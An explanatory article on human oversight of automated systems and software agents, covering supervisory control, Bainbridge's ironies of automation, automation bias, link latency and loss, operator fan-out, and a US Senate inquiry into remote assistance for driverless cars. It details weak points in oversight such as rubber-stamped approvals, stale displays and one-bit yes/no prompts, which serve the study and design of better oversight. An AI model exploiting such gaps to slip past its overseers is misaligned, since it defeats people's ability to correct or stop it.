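# Human oversight of AI systems when the link is poor, attention is short or the overseer's competence is unproven

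## What an overseer of an automated system does

The overseer of an automated system watches what it does and corrects or stops it when it goes wrong. Pilots oversee autopilots, control-room staff oversee power stations, and office workers have begun to oversee software agents, which are language-model programs that can edit files, send messages or buy things without a person carrying out each step. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight for high-risk AI systems. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes such oversight as a way to reduce the risks that technical safeguards cannot remove.

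Requiring oversight does not make it effective. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) names four things that oversight depends on: what overseers can know about the system, what they can change, whether they can keep their attention on the task, and what motivates them. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) calls these conditions epistemic access, causal power, self-control and fitting intentions, and follows an account on which an overseer needs all four. A well-informed person with a working stop button is not an effective overseer if they are drunk or do not care.

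### Supervisory control

Engineers call human oversight of an automated system supervisory control. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), the report of a 1983 workshop, compares it to a manager working with staff. The manager gives general instructions, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and summarize the results. In supervisory control, a computer takes the place of the staff.

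In the strict sense of the term, the computer also closes a control loop, meaning it takes measurements, acts on them, measures again and keeps adjusting without waiting for a person. A household thermostat does this. Somebody sets it to twenty degrees in the morning, it switches the boiler on and off all day, and the person returns to it only when the room feels uncomfortable. A looser sense includes a computer that only turns a command into detailed machine movements, or raw data into a readable display, and does not react to anything new by itself. The two may look the same to the supervisor, who sees and does everything through the computer.

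Sheridan and Hennessy's simplest example is a lift operator who sees a passenger about to step in and presses the button that reopens the closing doors. At the other end of the range is a nuclear power station, where electronics trigger the control rods and the coolant injection in an extreme emergency, while the staff take the follow-up actions and manage less threatening failures by themselves.

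The supervisor works in a cycle of planning the task, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening if necessary, and learning from the result to plan better. Sheridan, in *Automation*, lists diagnosis as a separate function between monitoring and intervening. It deserves to be separate because an alarm can sound without anybody knowing what set it off. Most of the work is intermittent, and more of it is thinking than handling controls. Nobody can follow every event in a complex system, so the supervisor has little chance of seeing a fault that the computer's summary leaves out.

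### Four roles

People use the word "oversight" for at least four jobs, which make rather different demands on the person who does them.

An overseer may approve an action before it happens, as when a bank transfer doesn't go through until someone confirms it on their phone. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, call this position a gate because the process produces no output without the human contribution. Amazon reportedly uses a gate for software, requiring a more senior engineer to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers (The Straits Times, *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*). The familiar weakness of a gate is rubber-stamping, in which the approver says yes out of habit.

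A driver who keeps a foot over the brake while the car parks itself is watching and interrupting. In this kind of oversight, the system goes ahead unless the person acts, and Baum and Laux call the person a switch. They point out that a widely used scale of automation levels places a computer that acts once a human approves right next to one that gives the human a limited time to veto, as if the difference were small. The difference is large, because if the overseer falls asleep or loses the connection, the first computer does not act and the second does.

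Some overseers answer the system's requests, as the attendant at a supermarket's self-service tills does. When a till registers an unexpected weight, it stops and lights a lamp, and the attendant clears the problem. One attendant can serve many tills this way, but only if the tills detect their own difficulties. A silent fault, which produces no warning and leaves the output looking normal, never generates a request. The job is called remote assistance when the person is far away and supplies information or advice to a system that keeps control of its own actions.

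A driver takes over control when they switch off the cruise control in heavy rain and work the pedals themselves. Taking over is the most demanding of the four jobs because the person must now perform the task as well as judge it. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) find the same jobs around software agents, where people clarify, approve, monitor and take over. They warn against treating the presence of a takeover button as proof of effective control.

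One person can hold several of these roles at once. Baum and Laux describe a car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes, chooses its own route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in an emergency before the driver could object. The driver can influence the braking only by adjusting settings in advance, such as the distance that triggers it. Other overseers, such as the university tutors in the work of Faas and colleagues, review outputs only afterwards. The tutors read logs of students' conversations with an AI learning assistant, which can help improve later answers but can't change those that students have already read. Baum and Laux propose testing whether the person can still act before the output takes effect. Someone who checks a batch of decisions on Friday meets this test if the decisions are held until then, but someone who reads a log even a second after the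 output takes effect does not.

### The chain from fault to correction

Whatever the role, a correction has to pass through roughly the same steps:

1. The system reports its state.
2. The report reaches the overseer.
3. The overseer notices that something is wrong.
4. The overseer works out what it is.
5. The overseer decides what to do.
6. The command reaches the system.
7. The command takes effect before the harm does.

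Gaube and colleagues describe oversight as a loop in which people monitor, assess the risk, decide, intervene, and then monitor the effects. For oversight to succeed, they say, the information must be available in time, and the overseer must detect it, interpret it correctly, and have the skill, authority and willingness to act. An intervention that addresses the risk must also exist at that moment.

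In an invented example, a delivery robot drives itself through a town while an overseer in an office watches through its camera. The robot's software has classified a flooded underpass as wet paving. Because the link is poor, the picture arrives late, and the overseer sees the robot approaching a ramp that it has already gone down. Latency, the delay between sending a message and its arrival, holds up both the picture and the overseer's command to stop. The link may also lose the command.

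Divided attention causes failures at a different step. The picture arrives in time, but the overseer does not see it because they are busy helping another robot across a road. Lack of skill mostly causes failures later, once the overseer is looking at the picture. They may mistake the water for a shadow, or recognise it and send the robot backwards into traffic.

A later step cannot make up for a failure at an earlier one, because it has only the results of the earlier steps to work with. Diagnostic skill does not help if nobody notices the fault, nor does a perfect connection if nobody gives a command. A quick decision can make up for a second's delay in the link if there was a second to spare, but once the robot is under water the stop command is useless, however good the judgement behind it. An overseer who misses one picture may get another chance with the next, but the whole chain must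 then run again with less time left, and whatever caused the first failure may well cause a second. The chance that the whole chain works is the product of the chances at each step, each conditional on the earlier steps having worked, so a sharper camera does not help while the overseer is looking at another screen.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) explains why automation itself makes it harder to fix overseers' lack of skill by hiring experienced people and training them. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about industrial process plants, with some examples from the flight deck.

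She argues that a designer who thinks human operators are unreliable will automate every task that has a known technical solution. The operator is left with an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate, typically including dealing with abnormal conditions. Automation therefore removes the easy parts of the job and leaves the hard parts, which become harder for a person who no longer does the easy ones.

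Automating a process takes away the operator's practice at controlling it. An experienced operator who has to bring a process to a new level makes few adjustments and gets there smoothly, while a novice overshoots and the process swings back and forth around the target. Physical skill of this kind fades without use, so after a long spell of watching, a former expert may handle the controls like a novice. The operator has to take over when something has already gone wrong with the plant, which calls for better than average skill.

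Operators who rarely run a plant by hand also lose knowledge of it. People recall more easily what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves better by acting on it and seeing the results than in a classroom. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of staff who had once run them by hand, and that their successors would never acquire those skills. Even an expert needs to know the plant's current state. Manual operators might arrive a quarter or half an hour before their shift to get a feel for it, but an operator who has to take over in an emergency doesn't have that time.

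Reducing the job to watching does not help. People cannot watch a display effectively for long when very little happens on it, so automatic alarms have to do the watching, and then somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it can no longer do so. The operator is also supposed to check the computer's decisions, which Bainbridge calls an "impossible task". The owners installed the computer because it decides better than the operator, and if human judgement was not good enough to make a decision, it is hard to see why it would be good enough to accept or reject one.

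That claim is too general. Checking an answer is often easier than producing one, and a person who could never plan the robot's route can still see that it is driving into water. The point applies fully where the overseer has no independent way to judge the result. The argument about practice is harder to answer, and the remedies are demanding. Bainbridge suggests a short period of hands-on control in every shift or, failing that, simulator training. Simulators cannot reproduce unforeseen faults, so the training has to teach general strategies. For failures that develop within seconds, she wants a reliable automatic response, and if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she says they should not build the plant.

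The most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may therefore need the most spending on training. Almost thirty years later, *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?* (Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues, 2012) used case studies from three technology-dependent fields to identify where the ironies persist.

### Automation bias and being out of the loop

An overseer with the skill and a good view can still go along with the machine when it is wrong. Automation bias is the tendency to trust automated output over other evidence, including what one can see for oneself. The Straits Times gives the example of drivers who followed their satellite navigation into rivers. The bias leads people to act on wrong advice and to do nothing because no alarm has sounded. In the invented case, the overseer sees the water but believes the label "wet paving".

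Warnings are of limited use because many people go on trusting machines after hearing them. General distrust is no better. Sheridan and Hennessy observe that operators who doubt a system may spend much of their time checking its low-level functions, and beyond some point prefer to do the job themselves. Their behaviour depends on how trustworthy the system seems, which can differ from how trustworthy it is.

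"Out of the loop" has a less settled meaning. The loop is the control loop of sensing, acting and sensing again. *The "Out-of-the-Loop" concept in automated driving* (Merat, Seppelt and colleagues, 2018) traces an early use of the phrase to a 1972 patent on automated aircraft control. Some writers apply it to any driver who has given up physical control, others only to a driver who has stopped paying attention to the road. An earlier international working group defined an out-of-the-loop driver as one "not immediately aware of the vehicle and the road traffic situation" because they are not monitoring, deciding or providing input. Merat and colleagues use both physical control and monitoring in their definitions. They call a driver who no longer steers but still watches the road "on the loop", and one who does neither "out of the loop". For oversight in general, an overseer is out of the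 loop in the important sense when they no longer have an up-to-date picture of the system and its surroundings.

Baum and Laux use "in the loop" differently, to describe a person's place in the chain of causes. By their definition, someone who must approve every payment is in the loop, even if they approve absent-mindedly and are out of the loop in the other sense.

Madeleine Clare Elish, an academic quoted in The Straits Times, compares the human in a complex automated system to a car's crumple zone, the part that absorbs the impact of a crash. In her comparison, the person bears the moral and legal responsibility when the system malfunctions, even though they may have had no real means of preventing it.

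### What a designer or assessor has to ask

Anyone who sets up such a job, or has to judge whether it protects anybody, needs answers to these questions:

1. Does the link carry reports and commands in time, and what can an overseer still usefully do when it is slow, unreliable or narrow?
2. How many systems can one person supervise, and what does a system do by itself when nobody answers?
3. Will the overseer notice a rare fault after hours in which nothing happened, or in the middle of another task?
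4. How long does a driver or pilot need to take control, and how well do they perform just after taking it?
5. When one person relieves another, on a ship's bridge for instance, what has to pass between them?
6. Which actions of a software agent should wait for approval, and does the stop command really stop it?
7. What would show that this overseer, in this arrangement, catches real faults?
8. What can developers safely train an AI system to do with feedback from people whose reliability nobody has measured?
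9. When should a system act on the overseer's decision instead of its own, given that the overseer may be wrong?
10. How good is the evidence behind each of the answers?

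## Supervising over a slow, unreliable or narrow link

A remote overseer's link can deliver messages late, lose some of them, or carry too little information to show what is happening. These problems need different remedies. A faster link does not help a delivery robot's overseer if the camera cannot show how deep the water ahead is. A sharper camera may add to the delay, because larger images take longer to send.

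### Moving and waiting

Delay makes people overshoot. For example, if someone pours a drink with a remote-controlled arm and tips the jug back when the glass looks full, the jug keeps pouring for as long as the delay lasts. In the early 1960s, some engineers thought delay would make it impossible to handle objects remotely.

In *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay* (1963), Thomas Sheridan and William Ferrell of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology measured how long a simple task took with and without delay. Operators steered a gripper that moved in two directions to grasp a small block, with a delay of up to 3.2 seconds between their control and the gripper. *Remote manipulation with transmission delay* (Ferrell, 1965) reported that most operators came up with the same strategy on their own, which Ferrell called "move-and-wait". They made a movement, stopped, and waited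 to see where the gripper had ended up before making the next one.

The strategy makes completion times predictable. If a task takes T₀ seconds without delay, and the operator has to stop and look N times, then with a round-trip delay of d seconds it takes roughly

T = T₀ + N(d + r)

where r is the operator's reaction time, about a fifth of a second. In an invented example, a job that takes 6 seconds without delay and needs eight stops takes about 32 seconds when the delay is 3 seconds. The number of stops depends on how exact the work is. Ferrell found that it rises in step with the logarithm of the distance to be covered divided by the permitted error, so each halving of the permitted error adds about the same number of stops.

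Ferrell's gripper was rudimentary. Black (1970), in *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay*, repeated the work with an arm that copied the movements of the operator's arm and hand. He delayed the camera's picture by 3.5 seconds by recording it on one video tape machine and playing the tape back on a second. A signal to the moon and back by relay satellite takes five or six seconds. Three students stacked blocks, moved a peg from one hole to another, and fitted a plate with a hole in it over a peg. They did this 360 times, half of them with the delay.

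All three students moved and then waited, though nobody had told them to. The tasks took about ten times as long with the delay as without it, a factor specific to these tasks and this delay. Differences in difficulty also mattered more with the delay. Black varied the clearance between the plate and the peg from half an inch to an eighth, which significantly affected the time for the final positioning with the delay but made no clear difference without it. Part of the reason may be the flat television picture. Without the delay, the students judged depth by jiggling the object around the target until it looked right, which is useless when every jiggle takes 3.5 seconds to appear. Their hands also drifted while they waited.

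Move-and-wait works because nothing in the scene moves unless the operator moves it. *Determining the Threshold of Time-Delay for Teleoperation Accuracy and Efficiency*, a study aimed at remote surgery, found that beyond a delay of about 1.5 seconds people began to move and pause, which kept them accurate but made them slow. When the task imposed a pace, as driving on a road does, pausing no longer worked. Accuracy then fell substantially beyond the same delay, and some people could not finish in the 90 seconds allowed.

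### Delay at driving speed

Suppose a car is travelling at 15 metres a second (54 kilometres an hour) and the link has a latency of 250 milliseconds each way. The car moves 3.75 metres before the overseer sees the picture and another 3.75 while the stop command travels back, so latency adds 7.5 metres to the stopping distance. An overseer who takes one second to see the danger and respond adds 15 metres, and braking at 6 metres per second squared adds nearly 19, for a total of about 41 metres.

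The link accounts for less than a fifth of that distance, so in a single emergency stop the person's reaction time usually matters more than the latency. Steering is different because it requires constant small corrections. Over a slow link, each correction responds to a position the car has already left, so the car may start to weave.

People usually quote 300 milliseconds as the latency at which remote driving becomes a serious problem. The figure comes from a 2019 conference paper by Stefan Neumeier and colleagues. In February 2026, US senator Edward Markey began an investigation of remote assistance for driverless vehicles, and his letters to seven companies cited the paper for the finding that latency as small as 300 milliseconds can reduce driving performance (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). His office's report on the investigation, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, later cited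 the same paper as evidence that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, which is a stronger claim. The report also compares the number with companies' one-way figures without saying whether Neumeier's 300 milliseconds were one-way or a round trip, which would change the comparison by a factor of two.

### What the driverless-vehicle companies report

The investigation produced latency figures, which are otherwise hard to find. The table gives the figures that Markey's office published, and the last column is calculated from them.

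| Company | Typical one-way latency | Worst case | Distance covered at 15 m/s during the longest of these |
|---|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms | 7.5 m |
| Motional | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms to it | not published | 4.5 m |
| Nuro | 200 ms | not published | 3.0 m |
| Waymo, staff in the US | 150 ms | not published | 2.3 m |
| Waymo, staff abroad | 250 ms | not published | 3.8 m |
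| Zoox | not published | 333 ms | 5.0 m |
| Aurora, Tesla | not published | not published | – |

The typical figures do not show how long the slower messages take. Markey's office calls them averages, but *Advice, not control* (2026) gives Waymo's as medians, which means half of Waymo's messages take longer. May Mobility's worst case is more than three times its typical figure. Waymo also compares its link to the blink of an eye, which it puts at 100 to 400 milliseconds. A car at 15 metres a second travels up to 6 metres in that time.

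Waymo and Senator Markey also disagree about whether where the staff sit matters. Waymo argues that physical distance matters much less than the layout of the network, because its American assistance centres are in two states over a thousand miles apart and have the same latency. Markey's office replies that the centres in the Philippines are slower by two-thirds. Light in a glass fibre covers about 200,000 kilometres a second, so 12,000 kilometres of cable across the Pacific add at least 60 milliseconds. Distance therefore probably explains more than half of the extra 100 milliseconds, so Waymo's argument holds within the United States but not across the Pacific.

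The companies mainly argue that none of this matters much, because advice tolerates more delay than driving does. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, gave no latency figures. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, wrote that if no specialist answers a truck's request, for whatever reason, the truck's safety should not suffer, because it can carry out a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. Motional replied that its cars usually ask for help when they are standing still or moving very slowly. Zoox replied that even if a remote assistant's view is stale, the car "would not act upon any resulting guidance that conflicts with reality". Waymo gives an example of a car that received a suggested path, spotted a cyclist about to enter it, and waited until the road was clear.

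Markey's office objects that the remote assistant may be looking at a scene that has already changed. It says that no research or federal standard identifies the latency at which remote assistance becomes dangerous, and that each company has in effect set its own limit. It also doubts that the vehicles reliably reject bad advice, citing a Waymo car that passed a stopped school bus after a remote assistant gave it wrong information. The office does not establish that latency contributed to that incident.

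The companies have the stronger argument about collisions, since a car that detects a cyclist does not need fresh advice to avoid one. But a car often asks for help because it cannot tell what something means, and there its own check is weakest. If a police officer waves the car through and then, two seconds later, raises a hand to stop it, a car that could not interpret the first gesture will not interpret the second either, so an outdated "go ahead" passes the check. Waymo says that its cars resolve the vast majority of their requests before the assistant has answered. That is reassuring about the easy requests, but it suggests that the requests still open when the answer arrives are those in which the car is least able to judge that answer.

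The latencies in the table also leave out most of the delay. Markey had asked how long after a vehicle's request a person starts to deal with it, and how long after the person's input the vehicle acts. Waymo, May Mobility and others answered with the time a message spends in the network. Waymo wrote that the whole loop, including the time the assistant needs to review the request and respond, takes on average "a matter of seconds". If it takes five seconds, half a second in the network is only a tenth of the delay, and the police officer could change their mind during the rest. A useful rule would therefore limit how old the information behind a piece of advice can be when the vehicle acts on it, rather than capping only network latency.

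No US federal rule does either. According to the February letters, only Florida required remote operators to be in the United States, but the source for the claim that no other state did was a 2020 paper. California has training requirements for remote assistants, which Zoox says it meets. Markey's office recommends that policymakers set clear safety benchmarks before the companies expand further.

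### Lost messages and the least that a link must carry

A late message still does some good if the situation has not changed much, and a lost one does none. Control theory has exact results about how many messages a link can lose, and how little it can carry, for one very simple kind of system. Let x be a single number that measures how far a machine is from where it should be. The machine is unstable, so between one message and the next its error multiplies by a factor a, which is greater than 1. A broom balanced on a palm behaves roughly like this, because the further it leans, the faster it falls. At each step the controller applies a correction u, and the world adds a small unpredictable disturbance w:

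next x = a·x + u + w

Suppose that the controller knows only that x lies somewhere within a certain range. One step later that range is a times as wide. A message of R bits can distinguish 2^R cases, so it can divide the range into 2^R equal pieces and tell the controller which piece x is in. The controller's uncertainty shrinks only if 2^R is greater than a, or in other words if

R > log₂ a

According to the data-rate theorem, if the error would double at every step without correction, no controller can guarantee to keep it within bounds unless the link carries more than one bit per step.

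For the packet-loss bound, the messages can be as detailed as anyone likes, but each one goes missing with probability p. When a message arrives, the controller cancels the error and only the newest disturbance is left. When a message is lost, the error grows by a factor of a, and its square by a². The old error's share of the average squared error therefore multiplies by pa² at each step, and the average stays finite only if

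p < 1/a²

For a = 2, the average squared error stays bounded only if the link loses fewer than 25% of its messages. Even below that limit the error can be large. It settles at five times its value on a perfect link when 20% of messages are lost, and at twenty-five times when 24% are lost. At 30% loss it grows without limit.

Rare, long runs of lost messages cause that growth. At 30% loss, the chance that ten particular messages in a row all go missing is about six in a million. But ten losses multiply the error by 1,024 and its square by more than a million, so such a run adds more to the average squared error than a single loss does. Because these runs are so rare, someone who watches the link for an afternoon may see nothing wrong with it.

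Both results assume that the system has one variable, that the controller knows a and can apply a correction of any strength, and that there is no delay. The data-rate theorem, in this form, also assumes that every bit arrives. The loss bound assumes that losing one message doesn't make losing the next more likely, which is often false for real mobile links. A robot in a tunnel loses every message until it comes out, so a link that loses 5% of its messages, all in tunnels, may be worse than one that loses 20% at random. Sending every message twice helps when losses are scattered, but not in a tunnel, where both copies are lost.

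If a is below 1, errors die away by themselves and neither bound places any requirement on the link. This is a strong argument for keeping the fast control loop on board. A car that stays in its lane and brakes by itself needs its overseer only for slower decisions, and a robot that has stopped safely can lose its link for an hour without drifting further from where it should be.

For software agents the bounds are only an analogy. An agent that tidies a customer database has no single error that doubles every minute, and a wrong deletion may do all its damage at once. Human overseers, unlike the theorem's controller, get tired and don't use every bit they receive. So nobody can calculate an agent's a and use the formula to set how many approval requests it should send per hour. Only rough lessons carry over: the faster an unnoticed mistake spreads, the more often the overseer needs to hear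 from the agent, and the longest silence may matter more than the average one.

### What a narrow channel leaves out

Only information about the error counts toward the rate required by the data-rate theorem. A high-definition picture of a robot doesn't help if it shows the wrong side. A channel can therefore be narrow even on an excellent network if its interface is a small form.

Suppose an agent asks its overseer, "Delete unused files? Yes/No". The prompt leaves out which files it means, how the agent decided that nobody uses them, and whether there is a backup. The reply carries even less information, at most one bit, so the overseer cannot agree to forty deletions and hold back two. If they say yes 99 times out of 100, each reply carries only about 0.08 bits on average, because the answer is nearly always predictable.

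A summary can include more than that, but its designer decides in advance what will matter. It also repeats the system's mistakes. The delivery robot's summary would report wet paving because that is the software's classification, so the overseer needs something that does not depend on that classification, such as the picture.

Some of the vehicle companies give their staff a wider channel. Zoox's remote assistants can see and hear what the car does, and they can also see what it plans to do next. Motional's staff can approve the car's plan or propose a different one, such as two lane changes in a row to get round a blocked pick-up area. Seeing the plan gives an overseer a chance to catch a misunderstanding before the car acts on it.

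A narrow channel is not always a handicap. In *A Computer Simulation Experiment of Supervisory Control of Remote Manipulation* (McCandlish, 1967), people moved a simulated block into a hole on a computer screen. They did not seem to do worse when they saw the scene only intermittently, or when the display gave no information about speed. McCandlish suggested that a small visual channel might be enough for such work, or that several operators could take turns on one. Like move-and-wait, this is limited to settings where little changes unless the operator acts. The simulated block could topple, but the simulation had no people who might walk in front of it.

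Stale information is more likely to mislead an overseer than missing information. An overseer whose screen goes blank knows that they cannot see, but a frozen picture of an empty street looks just like a live one. Stale information is easier to correct, though, if somebody knows how old it is. The display can show the picture's age or estimate where the robot has moved since, although no estimate will include a child who ran into the road after the camera took the picture. When information is missing, the overseer has to ask for it or do without.

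Commands can also become outdated before they arrive, as when "go now" was right when the overseer sent it but no longer is. May Mobility's letter mentions controls that prevent its system from executing expired commands. Similar controls would suit software agents. For example, an approval to send a payment could lapse after ten minutes, or as soon as the amount or the recipient changes.

### Choosing what to send

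A designer can choose between direct control, waypoints, goals and advice by comparing the time the whole control loop takes with the time before harm occurs if the machine carries on. The loop time is the sum of the report's latency, the person's thinking time, the command's latency and the machine's response time. If the loop takes longer, the overseer cannot prevent that harm, and the machine has to prevent it by itself.

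Direct control, in which the person steers and brakes, suits a control loop of a few tenths of a second or a scene that isn't changing. In driving at ordinary speeds, the person's reaction time alone is longer than that, and a slow link adds to the delay. The companies that keep direct control in reserve restrict it severely. Tesla's reply describes it as a last resort that can begin only when the car is stationary, and the software limits it to 10 miles an hour. At that speed the car travels 2.2 metres during a 500-millisecond round trip, instead of 7.5. Waymo has a tool that can move a stopped car out of a fast lane at 2 miles an hour, so the car travels less than half a metre during the same delay. Waymo says nobody has used the tool outside training.

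Waypoints suit a loop of several seconds. The overseer marks a path or a series of points, and the machine steers between them and brakes for anything in the way. The path has to stay good for as long as the loop takes, so waypoints work better around a parked lorry than through a moving crowd.

When the delay lasts minutes or the link is intermittent, the overseer can send only a goal, such as "wait at the loading bay", and the machine has to plan as well as steer. McCandlish tried an early version of this by giving his operators three automatic routines, which grasped the block, searched for the hole, and lowered and released the block. The routines had some advantages when the task was hard by direct control, but they eased the demand on operators' eyes more than they saved time, and people needed more training to use them. Operators also tended to want a picture while a routine was running,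 to reassure themselves that it was doing what they intended. Delegating a task may therefore reduce what a link has to carry by less than an engineer would hope.

Advice differs from the other three more in authority than in speed, because the machine may refuse it. It works with almost any delay, provided the machine can wait safely or manage without an answer. A driverless taxi can safely wait a minute for help in a side street, but not in the fast lane of a motorway, where waiting is dangerous whether or not anyone was steering remotely.

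All of these choices have to work even when the link is performing badly. A system designed around May Mobility's typical latency of 140 milliseconds would sometimes face 500. The designer needs to set two thresholds in advance. The first is the latency at which the system switches from direct control to waypoints. The second is the latency or length of silence after which the machine stops relying on the overseer and enters a fallback state, the condition it adopts by itself when it cannot go on and nobody answers. Tesla's software checks the quality of the connection before it accepts a remote command. During any manoeuvre that lasts longer than a moment, the machine must keep checking, since a link that was good at the start may fail when the vehicle is halfway across a junction.

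## How many systems one person can supervise, and what happens when nobody answers

Companies want one person to supervise many machines because it saves money. But even with a good link, a robot has to wait if its overseer is busy with another one. Somebody therefore has to decide how many machines each person supervises and what each machine does while it waits.

### The fan-out formula

The number of robots that one person can run at once is called fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, derive it from the way a robot's performance declines when it is left alone. The robot reaches the end of its instructions, drifts off course or stops behind a tree. The neglect time is how long the robot stays above a chosen minimum level of performance after the person last paid attention to it. The interaction time is how long the person then needs to get the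 robot working properly again.

Each robot therefore goes through a cycle of neglect followed by interaction, and takes up this share of the person's time:

interaction time / (neglect time + interaction time)

A person has only one whole attention to divide, so the number of robots is 1 divided by that share:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

A robot that runs for 27 minutes and then needs 3 minutes of help takes a tenth of a person's time, so one person can supervise ten. An ordinary car has almost no neglect time, the time it can run unattended, so one person can drive only one.

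The formula is easy to game. Olsen and Goodrich point out that slowing a robot down raises its neglect time, because the robot takes longer to reach the tree, but the robot may also get less done. Interaction time is even easier to game. Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Developing Performance Metrics for the Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, warn that a shorter interaction is not always better. Under the formula, an overseer who approves whatever the robot proposes within 3 seconds, without looking, could run 541 of the robots above.

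### What happened when people tried it

Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* tested the formula in 2004 with simulated robots searching a maze. Students raced for prizes, and each had 18 robots, more than anyone could use. On average, they kept 1.46 robots moving when the robots stopped at every obstacle, 2.94 when the robots could bounce off obstacles, and 5.11 when they could plan a way round. In a maze with fewer obstacles, the last figure rose to 9.09 with the same screen and controls.

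Olsen and Wood could not time an interaction directly, because most of it takes place in the person's head. They estimated its length by dividing the time that robots stayed active by the measured fan-out. If the formula is right, the estimate should be the same for all three kinds of robot, because the students controlled them all in the same way. In the first races the estimates were nearly the same, at 3.06, 2.77 and 2.88.

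The agreement broke down when they varied the robots' speed. Students kept 4.4 slow bouncing robots going, and each robot seemed to need 3.51 units of interaction. They kept only 1.6 of the fastest going, and each seemed to need 2.53. Olsen and Wood's explanation is that an interaction includes checking all the robots to see which one needs help, and then remembering what that robot was trying to do. Both take longer when there are more robots. Anyone who times the interaction with one robot and puts the result into the formula will therefore overestimate how many robots one person can supervise.

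Neglect time, or how long a robot can run with nobody watching, can also be too optimistic. Students stepped in earlier than Olsen and Wood's measurements predicted because they saw dead ends coming or did not trust the robot to get out of them.

One person can supervise many more robots if they don't have to deal with them one at a time. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, studied a commander who ran 100 robots of different types in a military field exercise. The commander's estimated workload often crossed the threshold for overload, but the missions succeeded. According to Oregon State University, commanders chose a "play" for the swarm and made small adjustments, as a quarterback does in American football. This is weak evidence that one person could supervise 100 delivery robots with unrelated problems, because no single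 play would solve them all.

The number of robots one person supervises can also change during a shift, for example when a colleague goes home and that person takes over their robots. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people seven-second clips of simulated drones and asked for the colour of the one that had vanished. When the swarm grew by eight or more from one clip to the next, accuracy was lower than for people who had just seen a swarm of the same size. Small changes hardly affected accuracy, although after a small decrease people tended to report a higher workload than the new number would explain. Spotting a missing simulated drone is very different from rescuing a robot, so the study is better evidence for adding robots gradually than for any particular limit.

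### Waiting

The fan-out formula assumes that the person turns to each robot the moment it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time that a machine spends waiting:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each of the robots in the example waits 3 minutes for its 3 minutes of help, the answer drops from 10 to 5.5.

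Cummings and Mitchell gave 12 people four simulated drones each on a mission against air defences, with one of four levels of automated help. A drone could wait because the operator was busy with another one or because the operator had not noticed a problem. The first kind of wait averaged 35 seconds and the second 263.7 seconds. Working on a problem took an average of 81.5 seconds. Including the waits lowered the predicted number of drones one person could supervise by between 36% and 67%, depending on the level of automated help. The exact percentages are very uncertain because only three people used each level, but the difference between the two kinds of wait was large enough that unnoticed problems probably do cause the longer waits.

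One version of the decision aid, which highlighted upcoming busy periods and suggested schedule changes, made things worse. Its users focused so much on adjusting the schedule that they overlooked drones in trouble, and they could not effectively control even the four drones they had.

A machine that asks for help avoids the unnoticed wait, except when it has a silent fault.

Cummings and Mitchell also cite several studies in which people's performance dropped markedly when they were busy more than 70% of the time. Under the original formula, they would be busy 100% of the time. With a 70% limit, the person in the example could supervise seven robots, before accounting for waiting time.

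### Requests that arrive together

Even seven may be too many, because both formulas use averages. Suppose the ten robots run for 27 minutes on average and need 3 minutes of help on average, but both times vary at random (exponentially distributed, the standard assumption in queueing theory). A robot then waits about 6 minutes on average before the overseer starts on its problem. On average, two or three robots are out of action at any moment, even though the overseer is idle a sixth of the time. With seven robots, the average wait is still nearly 3 minutes.

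Sharing requests among several overseers shortens the waits, because nobody sits idle while a robot elsewhere needs help. Waymo sends each request to a common pool of assistants certified to handle it, and no assistant watches particular cars. In a letter to Senator Markey, Waymo kept the ratio of assistants to cars confidential but wrote that about 70 assistants are on duty at any time and that its fleet has over 3,000 cars. That makes about 43 cars per assistant, or fewer if some cars are parked.

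The ratio alone doesn't show whether there are enough assistants. Waymo's cars drive more than 4 million miles a week, or about 340 miles for each hour an assistant is on duty. If each request took 30 seconds, an invented figure, assistants would be busy 70% of the time when cars asked for help once every 4 miles. If cars asked once every 40 miles, there would be plenty of assistants on an ordinary day. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* reports that none of the seven companies Markey wrote to disclosed how often assistants intervene, so outsiders can't do this calculation properly.

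On ordinary days, cars need help for unrelated reasons, so a large fleet evens out the peaks in demand, but this doesn't work when a single event makes all the cars need help at once.

In an invented example, ten people answer requests from cars, taking 40 seconds over each, so together they clear 15 a minute. Normally 5 requests arrive each minute, but an event across the city raises that to 30 a minute for 20 minutes. The queue grows by 15 a minute until 300 cars are waiting, and the newest of them will wait another 20 minutes. Once arrivals return to normal, the team needs another half hour to clear the queue. Averaged over the whole day, though, the load was about 5.3 requests a minute, and the manager's report will show that the team was busy for little more than a third of the time.

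### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* reported that videos showed Waymo's cars stuck at junctions with their hazard lights on. Waymo halted its service and resumed it a day later.

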